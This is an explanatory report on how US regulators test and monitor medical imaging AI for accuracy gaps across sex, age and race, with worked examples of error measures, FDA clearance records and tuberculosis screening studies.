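# Post-market surveillance of medical imaging AI as a precedent for auditing deployed AI across demographic groups

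## What imaging AI does and how its errors are measured

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and similar images to help clinicians find or assess disease. The United States and the European Union regulate it as a medical device, so its maker must show that it works before selling it and monitor its performance afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of the AI devices it has authorised, the first in 1995. The list had about 1,450 devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that radiology devices made up nearly 80% of the list at the start of 2026.

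After three decades of such authorisations, imaging is a natural place to study whether rules for software that reads scans can show how to check deployed AI in general for unequal performance between groups of people. Any such check, or audit, needs a way to count errors. Imaging has several, and one can show a gap between two groups when another shows none.

### Four kinds of product and their declared uses

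Triage software alerts clinicians to images that look urgent so that they can read those first. Under the US regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, it does not mark locations in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. Detection software searches an image for patterns that suggest an abnormality such as a tumour, according to RAPS's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* defines diagnosis software as software that assesses how suspicious a lesion is and leaves the decision to the clinician. Measurement software produces quantities and outlines, for example by tracing the border of an organ. One class of measurement software, whose makers have set out planned updates in advance, has had its own US rule since June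 2026, eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*.

Some products combine detection with diagnosis, but the FDA treats them as separate tasks. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency considers a method for testing whether software finds lesions unsuitable for testing how well it scores a lesion the user has already selected.

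Each product also has an intended use, which is the purpose, users and patients that its manufacturer declares. For example, the clearance record for Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, in the copy that Innolitics hosts, covers putting adult chest X-rays in order of urgency based on two findings, fluid around the lung and air around the lung. In US law, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines the term as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can include their statements, but also the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution.

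The declaration determines who should be included in the test. Results from adults don't show how the same software would perform on children. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes an experiment that ran a commercial tool developed for adults on children's X-rays. The experiment used the vendor's recommended cut-off, which was the best one for adults.

### A table of 1,000 chest X-rays

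Suppose software checks the chest X-rays of 1,000 patients for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. One hundred of the patients have it. The software flags 180 X-rays, 90 of them correctly.

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software positive | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Software negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, also 90%. The false positive rate is the remaining 10%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, from patients whose condition is known. A clinician looking at an alert needs the figure calculated along the row. Of the 180 flagged patients, 90 have an effusion, so the positive predictive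 value is 50%. Of the 820 unflagged patients, 810 do not have one, so the negative predictive value is 98.8%.

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines sensitivity and specificity in this way. It recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers report the two together with 95% confidence intervals and break down all results by relevant demographic subgroup. In the agency's example, a test detects 44 of 51 patients with a condition, giving a sensitivity of 86.3% with an interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. Small demographic subgroups can produce similarly wide intervals.

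The same 1,000 patients can be split into two groups of 500, with effusion four times as common in group A as in group B. In this example, the software works equally well on both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with effusion | 80 (16%) | 20 (4%) |
| Correctly flagged | 72 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 42 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 27% |

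An auditor who compares sensitivity finds no gap. A clinician who treats group B finds that nearly three alerts in four are false, against fewer than two in five for group A. Neither has made a mistake. The positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

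If software has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups but the prevalence of the disease differs, its positive predictive value will also differ, unless it produces no false positives. A rule requiring "equal performance" therefore needs to specify which measure should be equal.

How common a condition is among the patients tested has a large effect on predictive values in practice. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports a positive predictive value of 49.6% to 60.8% among unselected emergency patients, and higher values in high-risk groups where more than a third have a bleed. The negative predictive value stayed above 94% throughout. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* warns against applying its predictive values to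 ordinary emergency X-rays, because all its patients had also had a CT scan and disease was more common among them than it would be among emergency patients generally.

### The decision threshold

The results in the table depend on a chosen threshold. Most imaging software gives each image a score and counts the image as positive if the score is at or above that threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a comparison on 500 chest X-rays, the software had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 63.9%. Two young radiologists had lower sensitivities, 80.6% and 82.9%, and higher specificities, 93.2% and 95.5%. These figures alone do not show who was better at telling diseased lungs from healthy ones, since the software may just have used a lower threshold than the radiologists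 did.

To separate the two, researchers plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* reports an AUROC of 0.960 for one model, a figure that does not depend on the threshold chosen. Earlier testing had favoured a threshold of 0.350, but the best one on the new X-rays was 0.085. Despite the good ranking, a hospital that kept the old threshold would have had a balance of errors that did not suit its patients. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, researchers set separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients after plotting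 how many more alerts each gain in sensitivity would produce.

The same thing can happen between demographic groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine public image-analysis networks with 13 findings. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in a validation set. When they compared race groups within each of two US hospital datasets, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC. But the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 of the 117 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6.

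A group with fewer false alarms can also have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of clear X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of those from White patients. It also caught only 50% of true findings in the Hispanic or Latino group, compared with 70% in the White group. Hispanic or Latino patients received lower scores overall, so they were less likely to reach the shared threshold. Training the underlying networks on race-balanced data did not remove the difference. Separate thresholds might, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not try them.

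Despite their null result on ranking, the researchers could have missed real differences. At the first hospital, a typical model would have needed an AUROC gap of about 0.08 to reach significance even before correction for multiple tests, and the median observed gap was 0.06. They also tested research models, not products on sale. Two of their side findings still matter for audits. When they pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant race difference in AUROC, which suggests that a difference between hospitals can be mistaken for a difference between races. And when they treated repeated X-rays of one patient as independent, about half of their tests showed a significant difference in false positive rates between groups that differed only by chance.

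The threshold matters more for rare diseases. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham and Nguyen (2026) found that a model can rank patients acceptably and still miss most of those with a rare finding because their scores fall below the threshold. In one comparison, changing how scores were converted into decisions reduced the share of rare cases missed from 87% to 74%, so most were still missed. The change also improved results for the worst-served groups by sex, age, race and insurance.

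Researchers can remove the effect of differences in disease prevalence by resampling the test images. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) did this, giving each demographic group equal weight and the same disease prevalence. It then compared only AUROC, however, and an audit that compares only AUROC will miss the kind of gap that Lotfinia and colleagues found.

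### Knowing who is ill

All these measures depend on knowing which patients have the condition. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing this, such as a biopsy, a CT scan or a period of follow-up. Under the FDA's 2007 guidance, it must not take the new test's result into account. Where no such standard exists, the FDA wants manufacturers to report "agreement" with another method and avoid the terms sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

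Measured error rates depend on the standard used to judge the software. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* covers 940 patients who had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan. The researchers counted an abnormality only if the CT confirmed it and an X-ray could have shown it, which ruled out nodules under 6 mm and traces of fluid. This is fair to the software, since no radiologist could have seen them on the X-ray either, but counting everything on the CT would give a lower sensitivity. Error rates also depend on which patients are studied. The FDA warns of "spectrum bias" when a study leaves out important patient subgroups or hard-to-diagnose cases, and recommends including patients from different demographic groups.

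Errors in the reference standard can also hide differences in accuracy between groups. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in women and their reports serve as the standard, software that misses the same cases scores as correct, and the results don't show the gap.

In everyday use the reference standard is often missing. In the letter that Carey reports, the FDA gives the example of a screening mammogram, where a physician cannot tell for certain whether the software's alarm is true or false without sending the patient for a biopsy.

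### Before sale and after

Premarket review is the check a regulator or appointed certifier makes before a device may be sold. In the United States this usually means 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The review covers the device at one point in time and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, is based on the expectation that the device will stay largely the same. Post-market surveillance is everything done after sale to find out how the device performs and whether it harms anyone, including incident reports, studies and routine measurement.

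Surveillance would matter even if makers never changed their products. Much imaging software is "locked", meaning that the same image always produces the same output, but the images and the patients change. The FDA glossary defines data drift as a change over time in the inputs that a deployed model receives. In the example of groups A and B, the hospital might open a clinic in a new district, so that group B grows from half of its patients to three quarters. If sensitivity and specificity remain at 90%, the overall positive predictive value falls from 50% to 40%, and clinicians who still expect half of all alerts to be correct will trust too many of them.

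Drift can also alter sensitivity and specificity, for example when a new scanner changes image quality. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a discussion document that sets no policy, lists user behaviour and changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure among the causes of drift. It also states that the usual tests of AI devices, on past images or fixed benchmarks, cannot be expected to predict how the devices will behave in settings that keep changing.

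### General-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many products. An effusion detector, by contrast, takes one type of image from a declared type of patient and gives an answer that a CT scan can confirm or refute. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model may draft a letter for one person and discuss chest pain with the next. Its developer supplies it with no single declared use, and the organisation that puts it to work, called the deployer, decides what it is for and whom it will affect.

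## Getting a radiology product cleared in the United States

In August 2023 the FDA cleared qXR-PTX-PE, a triage program from the Mumbai company Qure.ai that checks chest X-rays for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air around the lung). Qure.ai wrote a public summary of its application, which the FDA (2023) posted with the clearance letter. For most imaging products, such a summary is the main public account of testing done before sale. Qure.ai's summary contains more information than most, including some results by sex and age.

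The program's declared use is limited to analysing frontal chest X-rays of adults and flagging suspicious ones in the worklist. Clinicians are not supposed to base decisions on its output alone.

### Classes, predicates and routes to market

US law puts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the FDA, good manufacturing practice and reporting of adverse events. Class II devices must also meet special controls, requirements written for a specific type of device. Class III devices usually need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route to market.

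A new type of device starts in class III, however small its risk. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) explains that this applies by law to any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976, until the agency moves it to a lower class. Most makers avoid class III through 510(k) clearance, in which they compare their product with an existing one, called the predicate.

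The first product of its type has no predicate, so its maker can submit a De Novo request asking the FDA to create a new class I or class II category. If the FDA agrees, later products can use the first one as their predicate. Caption Health submitted a De Novo request in September 2022 for software that measures how well the heart pumps, and the FDA placed the product in class II in February 2023. The agency did not add the special controls to the published regulations until June 2026.

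FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) had already placed triage software in a class II category, so Qure.ai needed only a predicate device. It chose Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which checks the same kind of X-ray for the same two conditions.

A predicate can even target a different condition from the new product. In March 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared a triage program from the Australian company Annalise-AI that looks for spinal fractures on chest X-rays. The predicate was Annalise's own program for finding pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The two conditions have little in common medically, but both programs move suspicious X-rays up a worklist. To address the difference, Annalise submitted new test results and cited another company's spinal fracture software as a reference. Equivalence to a predicate therefore provides little evidence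 of accuracy for a new disease or a particular group of patients, so that evidence has to come from the new product's own tests.

Almost every AI medical device reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on an analysis of the 1,430 devices on the FDA's list up to December 2025. Of these, 1,376 had 510(k) clearance, and the agency's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094, or 76.5%. The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, up from an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014.

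### The test behind the clearance

Qure.ai tested its program on past X-rays from US hospitals, with a separate set for each condition. The pneumothorax set had 613 scans, 201 of them with a pneumothorax. Three thoracic radiologists, each with at least ten years of experience, supplied the reference standard, so a scan with a faint pneumothorax that all three missed would have counted as negative.

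| | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans with the condition | 201 | 344 |
| Scans without it | 412 | 726 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 94.5% (90.4–97.2%) | 96.2% (93.6–98.0%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 96.4% (94.1–98.0%) | 94.9% (93.0–96.4%) |
| AUROC | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The pass mark was an AUROC above 0.95. Qure.ai listed its results next to those of the predicate, Lunit's program, which had a lower sensitivity (88.9%) and specificity (90.5%) for pneumothorax. These results would show that Qure.ai's program was more accurate only if both programs had read comparable X-rays.

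A third of the scans in the pneumothorax set showed the condition, which made the alarms look unusually reliable. Of 205 alarms, 190 (93%) were correct. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays showed a pneumothorax and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 35% of the alarms would be correct.

The makers of triage software must also show that it triages effectively, for example by shortening the time until a clinician reviews an urgent image. Qure.ai reported that its notification took 10 seconds on average to reach the worklist, compared with 14.66 seconds for Lunit's. These times cover only the delivery of the notification and do not show whether radiologists opened the flagged X-rays any sooner.

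Of the training images, 74% came from India, 20% from the EU and only 3.9% from the US. Because all the test images came from US hospitals that had supplied no training data, the test could detect whether the software failed to generalise to American patients. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, said all AI algorithms are required to be trained on data that reflects the intended patients. The regulation for triage software contains no such requirement, and Qure.ai's clearance suggests that the FDA will accept a largely foreign training set if the test set is American.

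For pneumothorax, Qure.ai reported an AUROC of 0.987 in men and 0.993 in women. Across four age groups, from 22–44 to 85 and over, the AUROC ranged from 0.986 to 0.992. The lowest figure was 0.925 (interval 0.85 to 1.00), for the 37 scans with no recorded sex. Qure.ai described the results as consistent across both sexes and all ages.

Qure.ai reported its pneumothorax results for men and women only as AUROCs, which measure how well a model ranks cases. The results are consistent by that measure, but two groups can have similar AUROCs and quite different false alarm rates at a shared threshold, as the chest X-ray models of Lotfinia and colleagues showed. Qure.ai had a threshold, since it reported an overall sensitivity and specificity, but it did not report those figures separately for men and women.

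Sensitivity by sex would have been more informative but imprecise. If 100 of the patients with a pneumothorax were women and the software caught 95 of them, the 95% interval would run from about 89% to 98%, so a difference of several percentage points between the sexes could go undetected. Smaller groups are even harder to assess, and only 12 of the 613 scans were known to come from the South of the United States.

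### What the special controls require

A product must meet the special controls for its class II category or it reverts to class III. The special controls for triage software are in section 892.2080 of the federal regulations, which eCFR reproduces along with the sections for other radiology software.

Under that section, the test set must include enough cases from "important cohorts" for the maker to estimate performance in each, with confidence intervals. Its examples are patients with particular confounders, effect modifiers or associated diseases, and images acquired in particular ways. Confounders are features that can cause the software to make mistakes, and Qure.ai's list included scarring and emphysema. An effect modifier is anything that changes how well the software works. That could include a patient's sex or age, though neither appears in the regulation.

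The maker must also summarise the results, broken down by relevant confounders, in the labelling, which includes the product's instructions. The sections for detection software (892.2070) and for software that combines detection with diagnosis (892.2090) have similar requirements but give different examples of confounders.

| Section | Type of software | Examples of factors for the breakdown | Names demographics? |
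| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 892.2070 (January 2020) | Detection | Lesion and organ characteristics, disease stages, imaging equipment | No |
| 892.2080 (January 2020) | Triage | Lesion and organ characteristics, disease stages, imaging equipment | No |
| 892.2090 (June 2025) | Detection and diagnosis | Anatomical characteristics, patient demographics and medical history, user experience, imaging equipment | Yes |

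Only the most recent of the three sections mentions patient demographics, and only as an example of a relevant confounder. None lists race, sex or age. Because the lists contain only examples, FDA reviewers can still ask for results by demographic group under any of the sections. But a maker of triage software who supplies results by scanner and disease stage has covered two of the factors listed in the regulation, and its wording does not require a breakdown by race.

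The June 2026 rule that followed Caption Health's request is also mixed on demographics. Makers must describe the demographic groups in their training data and give the demographics of the test data in the labelling. But the rule does not include demographic groups in its examples of groups that the test set must cover in sufficient numbers.

The sections for detection software and for combined detection and diagnosis software are also stricter than the triage section in requiring makers to show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it. For combined products, the test set must also represent the typical patient population, apart from extra cases added to enlarge important cohorts.

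All these sections require makers to describe situations in which the software may not perform as expected, and they list "certain subpopulations" among the examples. This is the closest thing to a duty to disclose a known demographic gap. None of the sections limits how large such a gap may be. Makers must measure and report performance in the important cohorts, and the FDA's reviewers decide whether a difference is acceptable.

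### The January 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for all AI devices, proposes much more detailed advice on demographic groups. The draft is not binding, and a final version would not be either. In FDA guidance, the word "should" marks a recommendation, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

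The FDA recommends that makers plan their subgroup analyses in advance and generally cover sex, age, race and ethnicity, as well as disease, hospital and equipment. It recommends this mainly because a good overall result can hide poor performance in one group. It also warns that a model may learn a false association when patients from different groups tend to come from different hospitals. If most of the diseased patients in the training data belong to one group, for example, the model may treat characteristics of that group as signs of disease.

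The recommendation on sample size is modest. A maker that claims a particular level of performance for a subgroup should have enough patients to support the claim statistically; otherwise, it should try to include "reasonable numbers" from each group. A maker could follow this advice and still publish confidence intervals too wide to reveal a moderate gap between groups. A maker without demographic data can instead explain why the data are missing, why the evaluation is sound without them and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

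Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Makers that test on foreign patients should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with patients and care in the United States.

The draft's labelling recommendations cover most of what an auditor would want, including the demographic make-up of the development data, the model's known limitations, and performance in important subgroups with confidence intervals. If the product has several operating points, or thresholds, makers should give subgroup results at each one where applicable. These results would show the differences in false alarms that AUROC leaves out. The FDA also wants makers to define their terms where necessary, since one organisation may record sex at birth under "sex" while another records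 the sex that patients report.

Makers may present this information in a model card, a short structured summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. The FDA suggests, but does not require, including a card in the labelling, the public summary or both.

The draft recommends less detail for the public summary. It recommends that makers describe the demographics of the training data, the test data and the intended patients, and state how they kept the training and test data separate, but it does not list results by subgroup. If makers follow the draft closely, hospitals that buy a product should therefore learn more than outside researchers about how it performs in different groups, unless the maker voluntarily publishes those results, for instance in a model card.

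In the draft, the FDA also says that makers should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, because testing beforehand may not control every risk from drift. The plan could track accuracy and possible causes of a decline, including changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, image inputs and user behaviour. It could also set out how the maker will correct problems and inform users. For planned software updates, the draft refers makers to the FDA's separate guidance on change control plans.

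The FDA says it generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the special controls for that type of device include one. The special controls in sections 892.2070, 892.2080 and 892.2090 do not. The agency can add such a control when it creates a new category through De Novo, and it can make monitoring a condition of premarket approval, but only 54 of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 took a route other than 510(k). Makers of cleared products still have binding duties after sale, including quality management and adverse event reporting, but these do not require regular measurement of accuracy by demographic group.

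The FDA has been slow to finish the guidance. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, for documents to be published if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The agency accepted comments on its priorities until 30 November. The guidance was still a draft nearly two years after it appeared, and the target for the final version was September 2027. It is not known whether the final version will keep the passages on race, sex and age, which for now show only what the FDA was considering in January 2025.

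### What outsiders can read

The Annalise products, which are subject to section 892.2080 like Qure.ai's program, show how much public disclosure varies under one regulation. Annalise used 589 X-rays from four US hospital networks for its 2023 spinal fracture product. The product's summary states that the set included subgroups by gender, age, ethnicity and race, but gives no numbers for any of them.

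In April 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a broader Annalise product that looks for five conditions. This time the company gave the make-up of its four test groups, totalling 3,252 cases. Between 80% and 85% of the patients in each were White, 13% to 17% were "Other", and race was unavailable for the rest. Between 6.5% and 8.3% were Hispanic. The summary gives sensitivity and specificity at five thresholds for four of the conditions and at three for spinal fractures, but only for all patients together. The "Other" category combined Black, Asian and Native American patients, so even results by race would not have shown how the product performed for each of these groups.

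Near the end, the same summary mistakenly describes the product, which reads chest X-rays, as providing effective triage for brain CT scans. The sentence looks like a leftover from another application, and it is a reason to be cautious about treating these documents as carefully checked records.

Two reviews have measured disclosure across the FDA's whole list. A scoping review published in 2024 examined public documents for 692 devices and found that 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. A cross-sectional study of all 691 AI devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 used a common codebook to extract the study design, results and demographic information from each summary.

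| Information in the public summary | Devices, of 691 |
| --- | --- |
| Demographic characteristics of the people studied | 31 (4.5%) |
| Performance by any subgroup | 60 (8.7%) |
| Performance by sex | 49 (7.1%) |
| Performance by age | 37 (5.4%) |
| Performance by race or ethnicity | 17 (2.5%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |

The two reviews cover almost the same devices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be. Their percentages also depend on how the researchers classified each document. The 691-device study counted more summaries as reporting results by subgroup than as reporting demographic characteristics, which is surprising because calculating results by sex or age normally requires knowing the patients' sex or age.

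Some of the gaps are less worrying than they look because the lists include scanners with AI components, for which sensitivity is not a natural measure, as well as software that detects disease. Many of the products also predate the FDA's recent advice. These points matter less for the finding on race. Radiology made up 77% of the devices in the 691-device study, and only 17 summaries for devices of any kind gave results by race or ethnicity.

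The FDA may have seen data that is missing from the public record. Its reviewers receive the full application, while the public summary leaves out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The special controls require the detailed breakdown to appear in the labelling, which may be available to a hospital but not to a researcher. Some makers file a 510(k) statement instead of a summary, promising to supply information on request.

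Annalise's two clearances show that data can exist without being public. The test set for the 2025 product reused X-rays from earlier applications, including the one for spinal fractures. The demographic figures missing from the 2023 summary therefore appeared in the 2025 one, as part of the ranges for the four test groups. The company evidently had demographic records for those patients, but it is unclear from the summaries whether it calculated error rates by race or whether the FDA asked it to.

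## Measuring performance by sex, age and race: tuberculosis screening

Readers who find no results by race in the FDA's public summaries can look in medical journals, where hospitals, universities and manufacturers publish studies testing products on sale. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 such studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 of the studies (14%), covering 52 products, reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for each group defined by sex, age or race. None of the studies of the other 200 products reported both.

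| Characteristic | Studies giving patient numbers by group | Of these, studies also giving performance by group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies in areas such as breast and prostate imaging, where a comparison between men and women does not apply.

Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to give results by group. Manufacturer funding had no significant effect either, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.49 to 1.92, so funding could have halved the odds of such reporting or nearly doubled them. One author designed and carried out the review, and the search dates from November 2024. The review counts what researchers reported and does not measure how much performance differs between groups. Official documents may not supply the missing results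 either. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the Japanese-approved products it covered.

To show how much this leaves unknown, Walston and colleagues used software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis. People whose X-rays score above a set threshold then have their sputum tested for the bacteria. Tuberculosis is a convenient example because a laboratory test, rather than someone's reading of the X-ray, can serve as the reference standard for who has the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) has also set a target for such triage tests of more than 90% sensitivity and more than 70% specificity.

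### What an overall figure can hide

Overall sensitivity is an average across groups, weighted by how many diseased patients each group contributes. If one group makes up a share x of the diseased patients, then overall sensitivity S is:

S = x × (sensitivity in the group) + (1 − x) × (sensitivity in everyone else)

For a given S, the group's sensitivity is lowest when the software finds every case in everyone else. Setting that second sensitivity to 100% and rearranging gives the floor:

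Lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Suppose the software finds 90 of 100 diseased patients, and 14 of the 100 belong to one group. If all ten missed patients are in that group, the software found only four of the group's 14 cases, or about 29%. This is the lowest the group's detection rate could be. If the software had missed 14 or more patients, the lowest possible rate would be zero.

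In the supplement to their review, Walston and colleagues applied the formula to the typical racial make-up of the datasets that reported it.

| Group | Typical share of patients | Floor if overall sensitivity is 85% | Floor if 90% | Floor if 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 64.8% | 77% | 85% | 92% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 0% | 29% | 64% |
| Black | 9.8% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 6.8% | 0% | 0% | 26% |

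These floors are worst cases, not estimates. Software is very unlikely to find every case in most groups and none in another, but an overall figure alone cannot rule that out.

The formula requires the group's share of diseased patients. Walston and colleagues used the group's share of all patients, which is the same only if the disease is equally common in every group. The two shares differ in one of the studies they discuss. Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*, tested CAD4TB, a program from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, on adults with tuberculosis symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa. The program's sensitivity was 89.8%, and the published percentages imply that it found 123 of 137 confirmed cases.

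Men made up 45% of the patients but only 32% of those with tuberculosis. With the correct share, 32%, the formula gives men a floor of 68%; using 45% would give 77%. Men's actual sensitivity was 79.5%, well below the WHO target, while women's was 94.6%, comfortably above it. The overall result, an average of the two, fell just short of the target.

### How many patients a comparison needs

Bosman and colleagues published results by sex, but most studies do not have enough diseased patients for a reliable comparison. Walston and colleagues calculated how many it would take to tell a sensitivity of 95% in one group from 85% in another:

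n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² / (0.95 − 0.85)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a gap where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point gap. The first square root measures how much the results would vary by chance if both groups had a sensitivity of 90%, and the second does the same for sensitivities of 95% and 85%. The bracket equals 0.832 + 0.351 = 1.183. Squaring that and dividing by 0.01 gives 139.9, so each group needs 140 diseased patients.

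If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, getting 140 cases per group takes about 1,400 patients per group, or 2,800 to compare men and women. Bosman and colleagues had results for 1,232 patients and reported 139 cases (the supplement to the review gives 132), about half the 280 required.

This is the standard sample-size formula for testing the difference between two proportions, although Walston and colleagues call it a Wilson confidence interval formula. A Wilson interval describes the uncertainty in a single proportion, but the mislabelling doesn't affect the answer.

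By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in the review (67%) were probably too small for an analysis by sex. In one of them, about 0.2% of 3,047 people had tuberculosis, and the formula would require about 85,000 people of each sex. Detecting a gap of five points would require about 560 cases per group by the same formula, four times as many as for a gap of ten.

A study that falls short of these numbers can still find a large gap, as Bosman and colleagues did, but its estimate of the gap will be imprecise. A simple 95% interval for their 15-point difference between women and men runs from about 2 to 28 points. They also compared patients by seven other characteristics, including age, smoking and HIV status, which makes it more likely that at least one sizeable difference arose by chance.

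### When groups are crossed

Software can work well for women, for older people and for Black people, each taken as a whole, and still work badly for older Black women. For a simpler example with two characteristics, suppose a test includes equal numbers of diseased patients in each combination of sex and age.

| Sensitivity | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 100% | 80% | 90% |
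| Men | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Both sexes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The software misses one in five older women with tuberculosis, even though there is no gap when its results are compared by sex alone or by age alone.

Finding such a gap takes far more patients. In the data that Walston and colleagues collected, about 47% of patients were women and a typical dataset was 9.8% Black. If a third of patients are 65 or over and the three characteristics are unrelated, older Black women make up about 1.5% of patients. A test with 280 diseased patients, enough to compare men with women, would include about four of them. To include 140, it would need about 9,100 diseased patients, or 91,000 patients in total at a prevalence of 10%. Comparing older Black women with a much larger group would take perhaps half as many, but the largest of the 21 tuberculosis datasets had only 23,954 patients. The hidden-gap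 formula gives this group a minimum above zero only if the overall figure exceeds 98.5%.

Testing many combinations also produces differences that are due to chance. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial groups make 40 combinations. Even if the software worked equally well in all of them, about two would differ significantly from the rest at the usual 5% level.

### How gaps arise

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, an early large study of such gaps, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained research models on chest X-rays from three US datasets totalling more than 700,000 images. They then measured how often the models labelled an ill patient as healthy. In the dataset with the fullest patient records, from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and those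 on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. But in a dataset from a government research hospital, men had a higher rate than women, so the direction of a gap at one hospital doesn't reliably predict its direction at another.

Some of the difference between groups comes from using one threshold for everybody. As in the models of Lotfinia and colleagues, the groups with the most missed disease generally had the fewest false alarms. Disease was also much less common among the youngest patients, and a model that has learned this will tend to give them lower scores.

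The training labels are another likely source. Programs had extracted the diagnoses in all three datasets from radiologists' written reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked how well such programs work for different groups. Doctors also underdiagnose some of the same groups, such as Black patients with chronic lung disease, and a model trained on doctors' reports can learn to miss the same diagnoses.

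Patients' medical histories also affect the software's accuracy. Bosman and colleagues found that its specificity was 75.1% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 46.8% in those who had, probably because old infections leave scars that look like disease. Any group in which past tuberculosis is common will therefore have more false alarms, even if the software has learned nothing about the group itself. Accuracy also differed between Lesotho and South Africa, but the researchers used different X-ray machines in the two countries.

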